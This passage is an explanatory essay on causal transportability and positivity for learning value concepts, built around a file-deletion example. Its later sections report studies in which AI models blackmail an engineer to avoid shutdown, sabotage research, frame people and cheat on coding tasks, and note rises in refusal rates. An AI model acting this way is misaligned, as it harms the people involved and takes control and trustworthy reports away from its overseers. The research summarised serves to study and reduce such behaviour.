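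Hidden common causes can also prevent judgements from carrying over, even when no selection node points at $J$. Suppose half of the files that users ask to delete are important, and people can tell which from the file names. When a file has a backup, people always accept its deletion if it is unimportant and accept it 60% of the time if it is important. On the test machines, where every file had a backup, they accept 80% of deletions overall. In the target, users back up all their important files and 60% of the others, so 62.5% of the backed-up files are important and people accept only 75% of these deletions. The selection node points only at backups, but $B$ is a collider on the path $S \to B \leftarrow \text{importance} \to J$, so holding $B$ fixed opens the path. The learned concept is then slightly wrong even for files with backups, where it seemed safe to apply. Recording importance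 as a factor and holding it fixed would solve this.

### A licence without data

Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a "license" to transfer results. The shared-rule diagram grants one, but for requested deletions the formula becomes

$$P^*(J=1 \mid \text{asked}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times P(J=1 \mid \text{asked, no backup}).$$

The formula is correct, but we cannot evaluate it because its last term is a source probability and nobody in the source ever judged such a case. That term is 1 under Rule 1, which makes the answer 100%, and 0 under Rule 2, which makes the answer 80%.

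The algorithm can't detect this because its only inputs are the diagram and the question. The diagram also doesn't rule out either of the two worlds in the earlier proof, since the source and target share a judgement rule in each. Dawid and Constantinou likewise require positivity in addition to the assumption that a mechanism is the same under two regimes.

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A trial compared two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and the other offering tests at a clinic. The researchers wanted to predict the effect in a simulated second population, 57% of whom were women. To create a gap, they removed all the women from the trial data. Among the remaining men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those directed to a clinic.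 Even if people of the same age and gender respond alike in both populations, more than half of the weight in the formula falls on women, for whom no data remain.

Licence and support therefore need separate checks. A table of counts can often show that support is missing, but no amount of source data can confirm that people in the target share the judgement rule.

### How much positivity a formula needs

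Work on causal graphs usually avoids the problem by assuming that every combination of values of all the variables has positive probability. In *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this assumption a formula needs. They studied effects within a single population, but the same reasoning works for transport.

A conditional probability such as $P(j \mid a, b)$ is undefined if $a$ and $b$ never occur together. A sum that contains an undefined term is undefined too, unless the term has a weight of zero. The shared-rule formula therefore needs

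$$P(a, b) > 0 \quad \text{for every } b \text{ with } P^*(b \mid a) > 0,$$

which is the one-sided condition from epidemiology again. The irrelevant-backup formula needs only $P(a) > 0$.

Reading the conditions off the finished formula may not be enough, because the derivation might also have relied on positivity at intermediate steps. Graph-based derivations use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for adding, removing or exchanging observations and interventions. Hwang and colleagues work out a positivity condition for each rule and show that the final formula holds if every step meets its condition. They also provide an algorithm that returns a formula together with its condition.

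Several formulas can give the same effect, each under different conditions. Suppose a patient's region affects both their diet and whether doctors offer a treatment, and diet affects the outcome. Adjusting for either region or diet gives the treatment's effect. If doctors in one region never offer the treatment, the formula that adjusts for region can't be used, but the one that adjusts for diet still works as long as some people with each diet receive the treatment. So it may still be possible to estimate an effect when the data rule out one formula. A mediator that did vary in the source, or a second source with different coverage, can sometimes provide the missing information.

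Sometimes nothing can make up for a combination missing from the data. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$, and the combination $X=0$, $Z=1$ never occurs. Two models share this causal graph and generate identical data, but a hidden factor that matters only for the missing combination is present 20% of the time in one model and 80% in the other. If someone set $Z$ to 1, the probability of finding $X=0$ together with $Y=1$ would be 10% under one model and 40% under the other.

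*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) explains where derivations depend on positivity. They often cancel a probability $Q$ from both sides of an equation, going from $P_1 Q = P_2 Q$ to $P_1 = P_2$. When $Q$ is zero, the first equation holds for any $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the second doesn't follow. Requested deletions without a backup have probability zero in the source, so any acceptance rate for them fits the source data.

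Ignoring positivity can also make researchers too pessimistic. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) points out that one published proof of non-identifiability relied on models that violate positivity. Such a proof does not settle whether data with full coverage would identify the effect. A developer who reads "not identifiable" therefore needs to know whether better coverage would help, as it would for the shared-rule diagram, or make no difference, as when the judges differ.

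When a factor varies continuously, as the age of a backup does, any exact value has probability zero. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) shows that the usual formulas can then fail at some values, even when they hold with probability 1. This should rarely matter in practice if judgements change gradually with the backup's age.

### What a robust agent must have learned

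So far we have asked what an analyst can compute from an assumed diagram. A trained model needs no diagram, but Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, a model that copes well enough with new situations must have learned the causal structure.

The agent observes some features of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. A shift changes one or more variables, for example by removing all backups, and shifts can also occur with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own.

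If the agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most a small amount $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under any of these shifts.

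The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to approve or refuse deletions without seeing whether a backup exists. Approval is worth 1 if there is a backup and −1 if there isn't, and refusal is worth 0. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ someone has removed any backup. If backups otherwise exist with probability $p$, approving is better as long as $(1-q)p > 1/2$. An optimal agent that switches to refusing at $q = 0.375$ must be acting as if $p = 0.8$. With many different shifts, the same method recovers the rest of the model.

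The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Judging a described deletion satisfies this, but carrying out a deletion may not. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment.
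- At least one possible change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the utility but never its average.
- The agent copes with shifts in all the relevant variables, including those it cannot observe.
- The utility function is known and stays the same.

The last condition matters most for value concepts, where the correct standard is what developers want the model to learn. The theorem still applies if the agent's task is to predict people's judgements and its utility is accuracy. An agent that predicted well under every shift, including the removal of backups, would have to encode the probability that people accept a deletion without a backup. The 1,000 cases do not determine this probability, so no training method that uses only those cases can be guaranteed to produce such an agent. Richens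 and Everitt likewise conclude that a transfer learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts only if its training data identify the causal model.

A particular model might still get these cases right, through a helpful inductive bias or knowledge from elsewhere. The theorem concerns what a robust agent contains, not how the agent acquired it. It applies only to agents that are robust to a very large set of shifts, and no finite test can establish that robustness. Adapting to new goals may require less than adapting to new environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an example of an agent that can pursue new goals optimally without knowing how two variables in its environment affect each other.

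Watching an agent in one environment reveals much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how each of two treatments works in its training population. They ask which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. One internal model that fits everything observed gives success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second. Another that fits equally well gives 40% and 80%, which reverses the choice. Although every combination of treatment and blood pressure had occurred in training, an unobserved factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, and the observations could not separate its effect from that of blood pressure.

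### Who knows the diagram for human values?

Nobody has a verified causal graph of how people decide what is acceptable, so it is fair to ask how useful a theorem about such graphs can be. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires the analyst to know, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a causal graph for one population. They reply that nobody can justify transferring a result without this knowledge, whether or not it is written down. They think researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because a stated assumption invites criticism.

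Bareinboim and Pearl show that the combined effect of all the direct causes of a variable carries over as long as no selection node points at that variable. The developer therefore doesn't have to explain why users request deletions or make backups. The developer does need a complete list of the factors that directly affect the judgement, which is still hard to compile, and a reason to think that people in the target judge by the same rule.

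With a diagram, people can say exactly what they disagree about. Someone who thinks a request is always enough would remove the arrow from $B$ to $J$. Someone who thinks the company has its own standards would add an arrow from $S$ to $J$. The developer can partly test for this second arrow by asking the company's staff to judge some of the original cases. If the staff reject a third of the requested deletions that everyone in the source accepted, the rule is not shared. If they accept them all, it is more plausible that the rule is shared, though the staff could still disagree with people in the source about deletions without a backup.

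But a selection diagram reveals only the assumptions its author thought to question. A developer who had never considered backups would draw a single arrow from $A$ to $J$, add no selection node, and conclude that the source judgements apply to the target unchanged. That diagram is wrong by Pearl and Bareinboim's definition if backups matter, because backups would then be among the unrecorded influences in $U_J$. Since they are rarer in the target, a selection node should point at $J$.

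## What can stand in for the missing variation?

The two-worlds proof implies that anyone who wants an answer for a combination that never occurred in the source has to add an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. Researchers who can't defend such an assumption change the question instead. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) does this because the average effect in the target is no longer identified once positivity fails in the population. But a developer whose assistant will run on machines without backups still has to decide what it should do there, and some assumptions are easier to defend than others.

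### A mediator that did vary

A mediator is a variable through which one factor affects another. Suppose people care about backups only because they limit how much work a mistaken deletion would destroy. The amount of work at risk, $M$, is then a mediator between the backup $B$ and the judgement $J$. Every source machine had a backup, but some backups were minutes old and others several days old, so the work at risk still varied.

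Judgements about old backups can then stand in for judgements about missing ones:

$$P^*(j \mid a) = \sum_m P^*(j \mid a, m)\,P^*(m \mid a) = \sum_m P(j \mid a, m)\,P^*(m \mid a).$$

The first step follows from the rules of probability. The second replaces the target's judgements with the source's. This is correct if people in both populations share a judgement rule and backups make no further difference once we fix the request and the work at risk. Since $B$ does not appear in the result, positivity has to hold only for combinations of $a$ and $m$. We can get $P^*(m \mid a)$ from the target's logs if they record when each file was last changed and last backed up.

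In the original example, people accepted every requested deletion. Suppose instead that they accepted fewer when the backups were older, and that the 80% of target machines with backups have the same mix of backup ages as the source. All figures below are for requested deletions.

| Work at risk | Accepted in source | Share of source | Share of target cases without a backup | Share of all target cases |
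|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 100% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| An hour to a day | 80% | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Over a day | 30% | 10% | 40% | 16% |

The formula gives 0.62 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 84%, for the whole target. It gives 66% when applied only to the cases without a backup, although nobody has judged such a case.

Pearl and Bareinboim derive a similar formula for a drug that affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol. After a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, other companies start selling products that lower it, and the drug's effect on cholesterol changes. The trial's results at each cholesterol level still hold, so analysts only need to reweight them by the levels now found among people who take the drug. The formula also allows the drug to affect the disease in other ways, because the trial included people with and without the drug.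 This isn't possible for a factor that never varied. If a missing backup also affects the judgement directly, every term becomes $P(j \mid a, \text{no backup}, m)$, and the source has no cases without a backup from which to estimate these terms.

Such a direct effect is quite plausible. Some people may object to destroying the only copy of anything, however little work went into it. If this lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points at every level of risk, the true figure for deletions without a backup would be 46% instead of 66%, but the source data would be the same. In *Unifying Statistical and Mathematical Modeling Through a Causal Inference Lens*, Zivich (2025) discusses a model in which COVID-19 vaccines protect people only through antibodies. This assumption rules out protection by other parts of the immune system before any data are entered. Zivich considers such restrictions undesirable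 but acceptable when there is no alternative.

The work at risk and the judgement must also have no hidden common cause. A file's importance could be one if users back up important files more often. The source cases with little work at risk would then mostly involve files that people are reluctant to delete. Without backups, this link between importance and risk would disappear, so the source's acceptance rates would no longer apply.

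Finally, the source must include losses as large as those in the target. This condition is the most likely to fail, because a backup limits the loss and the largest losses therefore occur without one. A category like "over a day" can hide the failure, since it covers both two days of lost work and five years. Suppose a quarter of the target's requested deletions without a backup put more work at risk than any source case did. These make up 5% of all requested deletions in the target. Their acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 83% to 88%. That is still much narrower than the range of 71% to 91% without the mediator.

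A developer can check the range of losses directly and use the variation that did occur to partly test for direct effects. For example, some source backups may have been on the same machine and others in the cloud. If people judge these cases differently when the work at risk is the same, something about backups matters besides the work at risk. If they judge them alike, it becomes more believable that backups matter only through the work at risk, but this hasn't been tested in cases with no backup.

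### Borrowing from a second source

Another company may already have judged deletions on machines without backups. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, use "data fusion" to mean combining datasets collected from different populations or by different methods. In the simplest case, the second source supplies the one term the first lacks, $P(j \mid \text{asked, no backup})$. Positivity then has to hold only for the sources jointly, so each combination in the target must occur in at least one of them. But every source that contributes judgements must share the target's judgement rule.

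The second source need not contain any judgements at all. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, describe a treatment $X$ that affects an outcome $Y$ through a biomarker $Z$. In one population the biomarker responds to the treatment as it does in the target, and in the other the outcome responds to the biomarker as it does in the target. Neither population is enough on its own, but together they give

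$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^{(1)}(z \mid do(x))\,P^{(2)}(y \mid do(z)).$$

For deletions, an IT department's incident records might show how much work people lose when there is no backup, and the 1,000 judged cases would show how people judge a given amount of work at risk. Combining the two sources helps if the target's logs don't record when files were last changed. The combination still relies on the mediator assumptions, since the diagram has no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$. As with a single source, the developer has to check coverage separately.

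Pooling is riskiest when the factor varies between the sources but not within them. Suppose the first company always has backups and its staff accept every requested deletion, while the second never has them and its staff accept 40%. The pooled data include all four combinations of requests and backups, and a model trained on them will learn that backups have a large effect. But the 60-point gap could come entirely from stricter staff at the second company. If the target's staff judge like those at the first company, they will accept 88% of requested deletions if backups explain the gap, and 100% if the difference in strictness explains it. More cases from either company would not show which explanation is right.

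Asking both groups to judge the same backed-up deletions is again a partial test. If the second company's staff also accept all the requested deletions, backups become the more likely explanation, though they might still be unusually strict about missing backups.

### Assumptions about the shape of the rule

Developers may hope that a simple formula will fill the gap, since a straight line fitted to half of a graph also gives values for the other half. Suppose each factor contributes to the score separately:

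$$y = f_1(a) + f_2(b).$$

In the source, $b$ is always 1, so the judgements determine $f_1(0) + f_2(1)$ and $f_1(1) + f_2(1)$. Neither sum includes $f_2(0)$, so it can take any value without changing any prediction about the source. Additivity therefore does not determine the effect of a factor that never varied.

In the earlier example, there were ten yes-or-no factors, one of them constant, and 512 unseen combinations. If the constant factor adds the same amount to the score whatever the other nine are, only one number is missing, the difference between $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$. Enough judgements of a single unseen combination would determine that number, and with it the scores of the other 511.

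Additivity is more powerful when the source contains each value but not each combination. Let the score again be the score for deleting the files minus the score for leaving them alone, and suppose the source covers three of the four cases:

| | Backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 3 | ? |
| Not asked | −2 | −5 |

Losing the backup lowers the score by 3 points when the user did not ask, so under additivity it also lowers it by 3 points when the user did ask. The missing score is 0, which under the Bradley-Terry model means people would choose deletion half the time.

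For two factors there is a simple test of when this works. Draw a point for each value of each factor, and a line between two values whenever they occurred together in the source. Additivity determines the score of every combination exactly when the lines connect all the points:

1. If the points are connected, some path leads from any value of the first factor to any value of the second. Adding and subtracting the known scores along the path, with alternating signs, cancels everything except the two values at its ends. That leaves the score of their combination. In the table this is 3 − (−2) + (−5) = 0.
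2. If the points fall into separate groups, pick one group. Add a constant $c$ to $f_1$ for every value in it that belongs to the first factor, and subtract $c$ from $f_2$ for every value that belongs to the second. All the scores seen in the source stay the same, because the two changes cancel, but the scores of combinations that join this group to another change by $c$ in one direction or the other.

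If a backup always exists in the source, "no backup" is a point with no lines, so the source fails the test. The perfect correlation described earlier, where a backup exists exactly when the user asked, also fails. One line joins "asked" to "backup" and another joins "not asked" to "no backup", but no line connects the two pairs. So even under additivity, a source that contains every value may not be enough.

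Results on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, also provide no score for a value that never occurred. In 2022 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma proved that additive models can extrapolate to new joint distributions of continuous features if each feature's own distribution changes little and the features are not too strongly correlated in training. In 2023 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave conditions for generalisation in models that combine parts in more complicated ways. These require the model to combine the parts as the real process does.

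Values may not be additive. A backup usually counts in favour of deleting a file, because the user can restore it. But if someone has asked a company to erase their personal data, a surviving backup counts against the deletion, because the data are still there. An additive model would apply the first effect to the second kind of request and get its direction wrong.

Additivity also depends on the scale. The three known scores in the table correspond to choosing deletion about 95%, 12% and 1% of the time. If we assume the percentages are additive instead of the scores, the missing case comes out at 84%, not 50%. Three cells cannot show which scale is right, because additivity on either scale fits them perfectly.

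Assumptions about shape can instead relax the requirement that populations share mechanisms. The review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* describes a 2021 method by Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl that can transport an effect when only some mechanisms match, because it constrains how the causes of an outcome interact. They applied it to trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal. The review lists positivity among the method's assumptions.

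### Knowledge from outside the data

Epidemiologists often know something about the patients missing from their data. In the earlier example of text messages offering tests for sexually transmitted infections, Zivich and colleagues removed the women from a trial's data and then combined two models to fill the gap. A statistical model fitted to the men's data predicts how likely men are to take a test. A second model, based on other studies or expert opinion, shifts these predictions to apply to women:

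$$P(Y^a = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 a + \alpha_2 \,\text{age} + \beta_0 W + \beta_1 a W\big)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for the message offering a home kit, $W$ is 1 for women, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The men's data determine the $\alpha$ terms but contain no information about $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, so the researchers specify a range of plausible values for those two, draw from it thousands of times, and report how much the answer varies.

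A simulation tested this on 2,000 datasets. In the simulated target population, two thirds of the patients were women, and offering home kits raised the share of patients who took a test by 21.7 percentage points. The accurate outside estimate came from a second simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women.

| Assumption about women | Average error (points) | Width of 95% interval (points) | Intervals containing the true effect |
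|---|---|---|---|
| Gender makes no difference | +10.6 | 11 | 4% |
| The difference is centred on zero but uncertain | +7.8 | 43 | 100% |
| Accurate outside estimate | −0.2 | 17 | 98% |
| Outside estimate with its sign reversed | +20.5 | 16 | 0% |

Accurate outside knowledge almost removed the error. The reversed estimate nearly doubled it, and its narrow interval would have given the analyst no warning.

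Outside knowledge can also take the form of limits. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HIV. A trial in the 1990s compared two-drug with one-drug treatment. Its outcome was the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell per cubic millimetre of blood. This count falls as HIV progresses. The analysis included 276 women from the trial, whose starting counts ranged from 124 to 771. The target was a study of 1,932 women whose counts ranged from 0 to 1,972. About 71% of them were within the trial's range, 20% were below it and 9% were above.

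For women within the range, the trial data implied that the second drug raised the count by 78 after 20 weeks. For the others, the researchers used earlier small studies to set limits on the drug's effect. They assumed that it was between −20 and 150 for women below the range and between −20 and 100 for women above it. The limits for the whole target are then

$$0.71 \times 78 - 0.29 \times 20 \approx 50 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.71 \times 78 + 0.20 \times 150 + 0.09 \times 100 \approx 94.$$

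Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between 23 and 120, so the second drug looks beneficial throughout. Extending the trial's fitted curve to all the women gave an estimate of 51, but the 95% interval ran from −47 to 150, so harm could not be ruled out.

Zivich and colleagues argue that extending a curve, which uses only the data, is a special case of their own method in which the analyst is certain that the outside model contributes exactly zero. That assumption makes it less cautious than it may look. In their simulations, the relationship was a straight line within the trial's range. Extending that line gave an average error of 1% when the relationship stayed straight beyond the range and 22% when it bent there. The share of intervals containing the true value fell from 95% to 7%.

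All of this depends on what Zivich calls the "model-capture" assumption, that the range of values fed into the outside model includes the true one. The outside knowledge may also come from a different population, in which case it has to be transported too. Zivich estimates that a dose of the drug amlodipine would bring between 23% and 91% of American adults with high blood pressure below the usual threshold a day later. But some of the drug data came from South Korean men who weighed 68 kg on average, compared with 84 kg for the Americans, and body weight affects the drug's concentration. Another model that Zivich discusses used a figure from children aged 7 to 12 for how often adults touch their mouths.

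Value concepts have no science like pharmacology to draw on, so verdicts on the unseen cases would have to come from another source, such as stated principles. The principle "Get confirmation before doing anything irreversible" applies to a requested deletion of data that has no backup, even if no judged example involved such a deletion. Similarly, a legal duty to keep certain records forbids destroying the only copy, no matter who asks. But such laws settle only a few cases, and a legal deletion can still be unacceptable.

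The reasons people give for their verdicts may be more useful. Someone who accepts a deletion might add, "It's fine, they can restore it." That comment mentions a factor that was the same in all 1,000 cases, so the verdicts alone could not reveal it. But people sometimes give reasons that did not influence them, and they rarely say how much weight a factor should get.

Principles and reasons may therefore be better for setting limits than for giving exact answers. In the original example, people accept every requested deletion when there is a backup, and the overall acceptance rate in the target could be from 80% to 100%. If the developer concludes from the stated reasons that people would accept at most 30% of requested deletions without a backup, the range narrows to 80–86%.

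A developer can check whether a principle agrees with the 1,000 judgements. Disagreement would be a reason to doubt the principle, but agreement proves little, because Rules 1 and 2 both match all of them. Even with better data, this problem would differ from the medical one. If a later trial includes women and contradicts the simulation, the simulation was wrong. But if people later accept a deletion that a principle forbids, either the principle or their judgement could be wrong, and the developer has to decide which one the concept is meant to follow.

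### Deciding that the factor is irrelevant

The simplest substitute is to assume that the missing factor doesn't matter. If backups never change the correct judgement, Rule 1 applies everywhere and nothing is missing. This assumption takes no extra work, but that doesn't make it a weaker commitment than building an outside model. As Zivich and colleagues write, "complexity of implementation is often confused with strength of assumptions". Leaving out gender amounts to setting $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to exactly zero, as in the first row of their table. Someone who thinks a factor is probably irrelevant can instead use a range centred on zero, as in the second row, and accept a wider interval.

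Predictive accuracy can't justify leaving the factor out. A procedure that keeps only the factors that improve predictions on the source will always discard backups, because a column that never changes can't improve predictions. For the same reason, an experiment that removes the column and finds no change in accuracy can't justify leaving the factor out.

Better evidence can come from a second source in which the factor varied and made no difference, as long as the people in that source judge by the target's rule. It can also help to know how the judgements were made. If the people who judged the cases could not see whether a backup existed, and nothing they did see depended on it, then backups did not affect their verdicts. That would justify using Rule 1 to predict what such people would say. It would not show that they were right to ignore backups, since they might have cared a great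 deal about them if they had known about them.

For some factors, the justification is moral instead of empirical. A developer may decide that an assistant should treat the same request the same way whatever the user's nationality, even if every example came from users in one country. This is a decision about what the concept should be, so no finding about how people judge foreign users could refute it. The decision still needs an argument, because nationality might properly matter to a question about visas, and a general rule to ignore it would then produce bad answers.

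| Substitute | Main assumption | What it delivers | Can the developer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The factor acts only through something that varied, with no hidden common cause and enough range | Judgements for unseen values of the factor | The range, yes; the rest only partly |
| Second source | Its people judge by the target's rule | The missing terms of the formula | Partly, by having both groups judge the same cases |
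| Additivity | The factors do not interact on the chosen scale | Unseen combinations of connected values, but nothing for a value that never occurred | Only where the source covers enough combinations |
| Outside knowledge | The stated range contains the true value | An estimate or limits for the missing part | Only against cases the source covers |
| Irrelevance | The factor never changes the correct judgement | The source rule, unchanged | Not with source data |

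## Does pretraining supply what the value examples leave out?

A language model already knows a great deal when its value training starts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of which records what people approve of, regret or complain about. A backup existed in all 1,000 judged deletions, but plenty of people have written online about deleting the only copy of something. A factor that was constant in the value examples may therefore have varied in pretraining.

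Pretraining could in principle fill the gap. Since the 1,000 judgements favour neither Rule 1 nor Rule 2, an ideal learner would rely entirely on the pretraining text to judge deletions that were requested but have no backup. But that text includes careful system administrators, careless ones, and fictional computers that destroy things on purpose, so it is not a set of judgements by the people whose standards the developer wants. Pretraining resembles a second source with very wide coverage, and a second source helps only if its people judge by the target's rule.

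### One set of preferences, two base models

Researchers can isolate the influence of pretraining by training different pretrained models on the same value examples. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this with two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They turned each into a reward model with the same comparisons and settings, then had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively high ranks to words about individual freedom and achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". The two language models already differed in this way before any preference training.

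With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset made it small, but a model from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. A gap that shrinks as comparisons accumulate suggests that they contained a little evidence on the question, as they would if a factor value were rare. If the factor were constant, they would contain none, and the base model would presumably matter more. There is no agreed answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so the experiment shows that pretraining can influence a value judgement, but not that the resulting judgement is good.

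### Safety training without tools

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models in these tests could use tools, such as an email account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4, Anthropic's main model family at the time, behaved this way. They concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The vast majority of the safety examples were chats in which the model had no tools. They think that where safety training covers too little, a model reverts to its pretraining prior, meaning the behaviour that pretraining taught it to predict, and that Claude 4 therefore treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic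 story about an AI.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training had shaped how Claude behaves, while ideas about other AIs came mostly from pretraining. To change those ideas, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. So text of the kind used in pretraining can change behaviour that the safety examples did not cover. The drop is weaker evidence about what caused the original failures, since a remedy can work without removing the cause.

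Kutasov and colleagues also compared several sets of value examples for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
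| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain demonstrations closely resembled the tests, with an AI facing its own dilemma in every example, yet they removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. The advice examples worked most efficiently, although they were much less similar to the tests because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Latent positivity may explain this. If the tests depend on understanding why blackmail is wrong, advice to a user can convey that as well as a demonstration can. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, though. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no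 added examples.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmails anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied part of the missing factor, the availability of tools. They took chats in which users made harmful requests and added tool definitions and longer, more varied background instructions. The users' messages stayed the same, and the model never had a reason to use the tools. During reinforcement learning on a mix that included these chats, the model improved faster on the dilemma tests than with the plain chats alone, a gain the researchers call "small but significant". Because they changed the tools and the instructions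 together, we can't tell how much the tools contributed.

Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, so even Claude Opus 4.5's 0% on the dilemma tests does not rule out harmful actions elsewhere. They worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, do not fully understand why their methods work, and warn that other companies may get different results.

### Value training in a single domain

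In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour learned in one domain carries over to others. They generated conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing power on standard data alone.

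The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately developed evaluations, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The researchers then restricted the 5% to health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health, and 14 of those improvements were statistically significant. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve without cheating, it scored 40% for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 14%.

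The topics of the conversations do not explain the gains. When the researchers used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Caution may explain some of the gains, since the model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the comparison model. But the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered.

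It is less clear how new the situations were, because the health-only model shared the other 95% of its training with the comparison model, and that part may well have included coding. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a test of truthfulness and a test of cheating at code may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. If so, latent positivity could hold even though the added examples contained no coding, because the health conversations included both honest and dishonest answers, and honesty is as right in coding as in medicine.

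### Changing what the model reads

Other researchers have changed the pretraining text itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. One set of scenarios covered the same topics as the documents, and the other came from a textbook for which they had generated no documents.

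| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matching topics | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference survived later training. Both models received identical instruction and safety training and were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose a bad answer on 9% of the matching questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The prior may have lasted partly because the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, and contained little about the subjects of the test questions, such as deception and seeking power.

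The textbook questions were new in content but had the same two-choice format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes tests that were less similar to the documents. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs. A second copy got the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third got neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks but no safety training, so that any differences would come from the documents.

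On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the first two models behaved about equally well on most measures, and on average both did better than the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly. So the documents' message had less effect as the tests became less like the documents.

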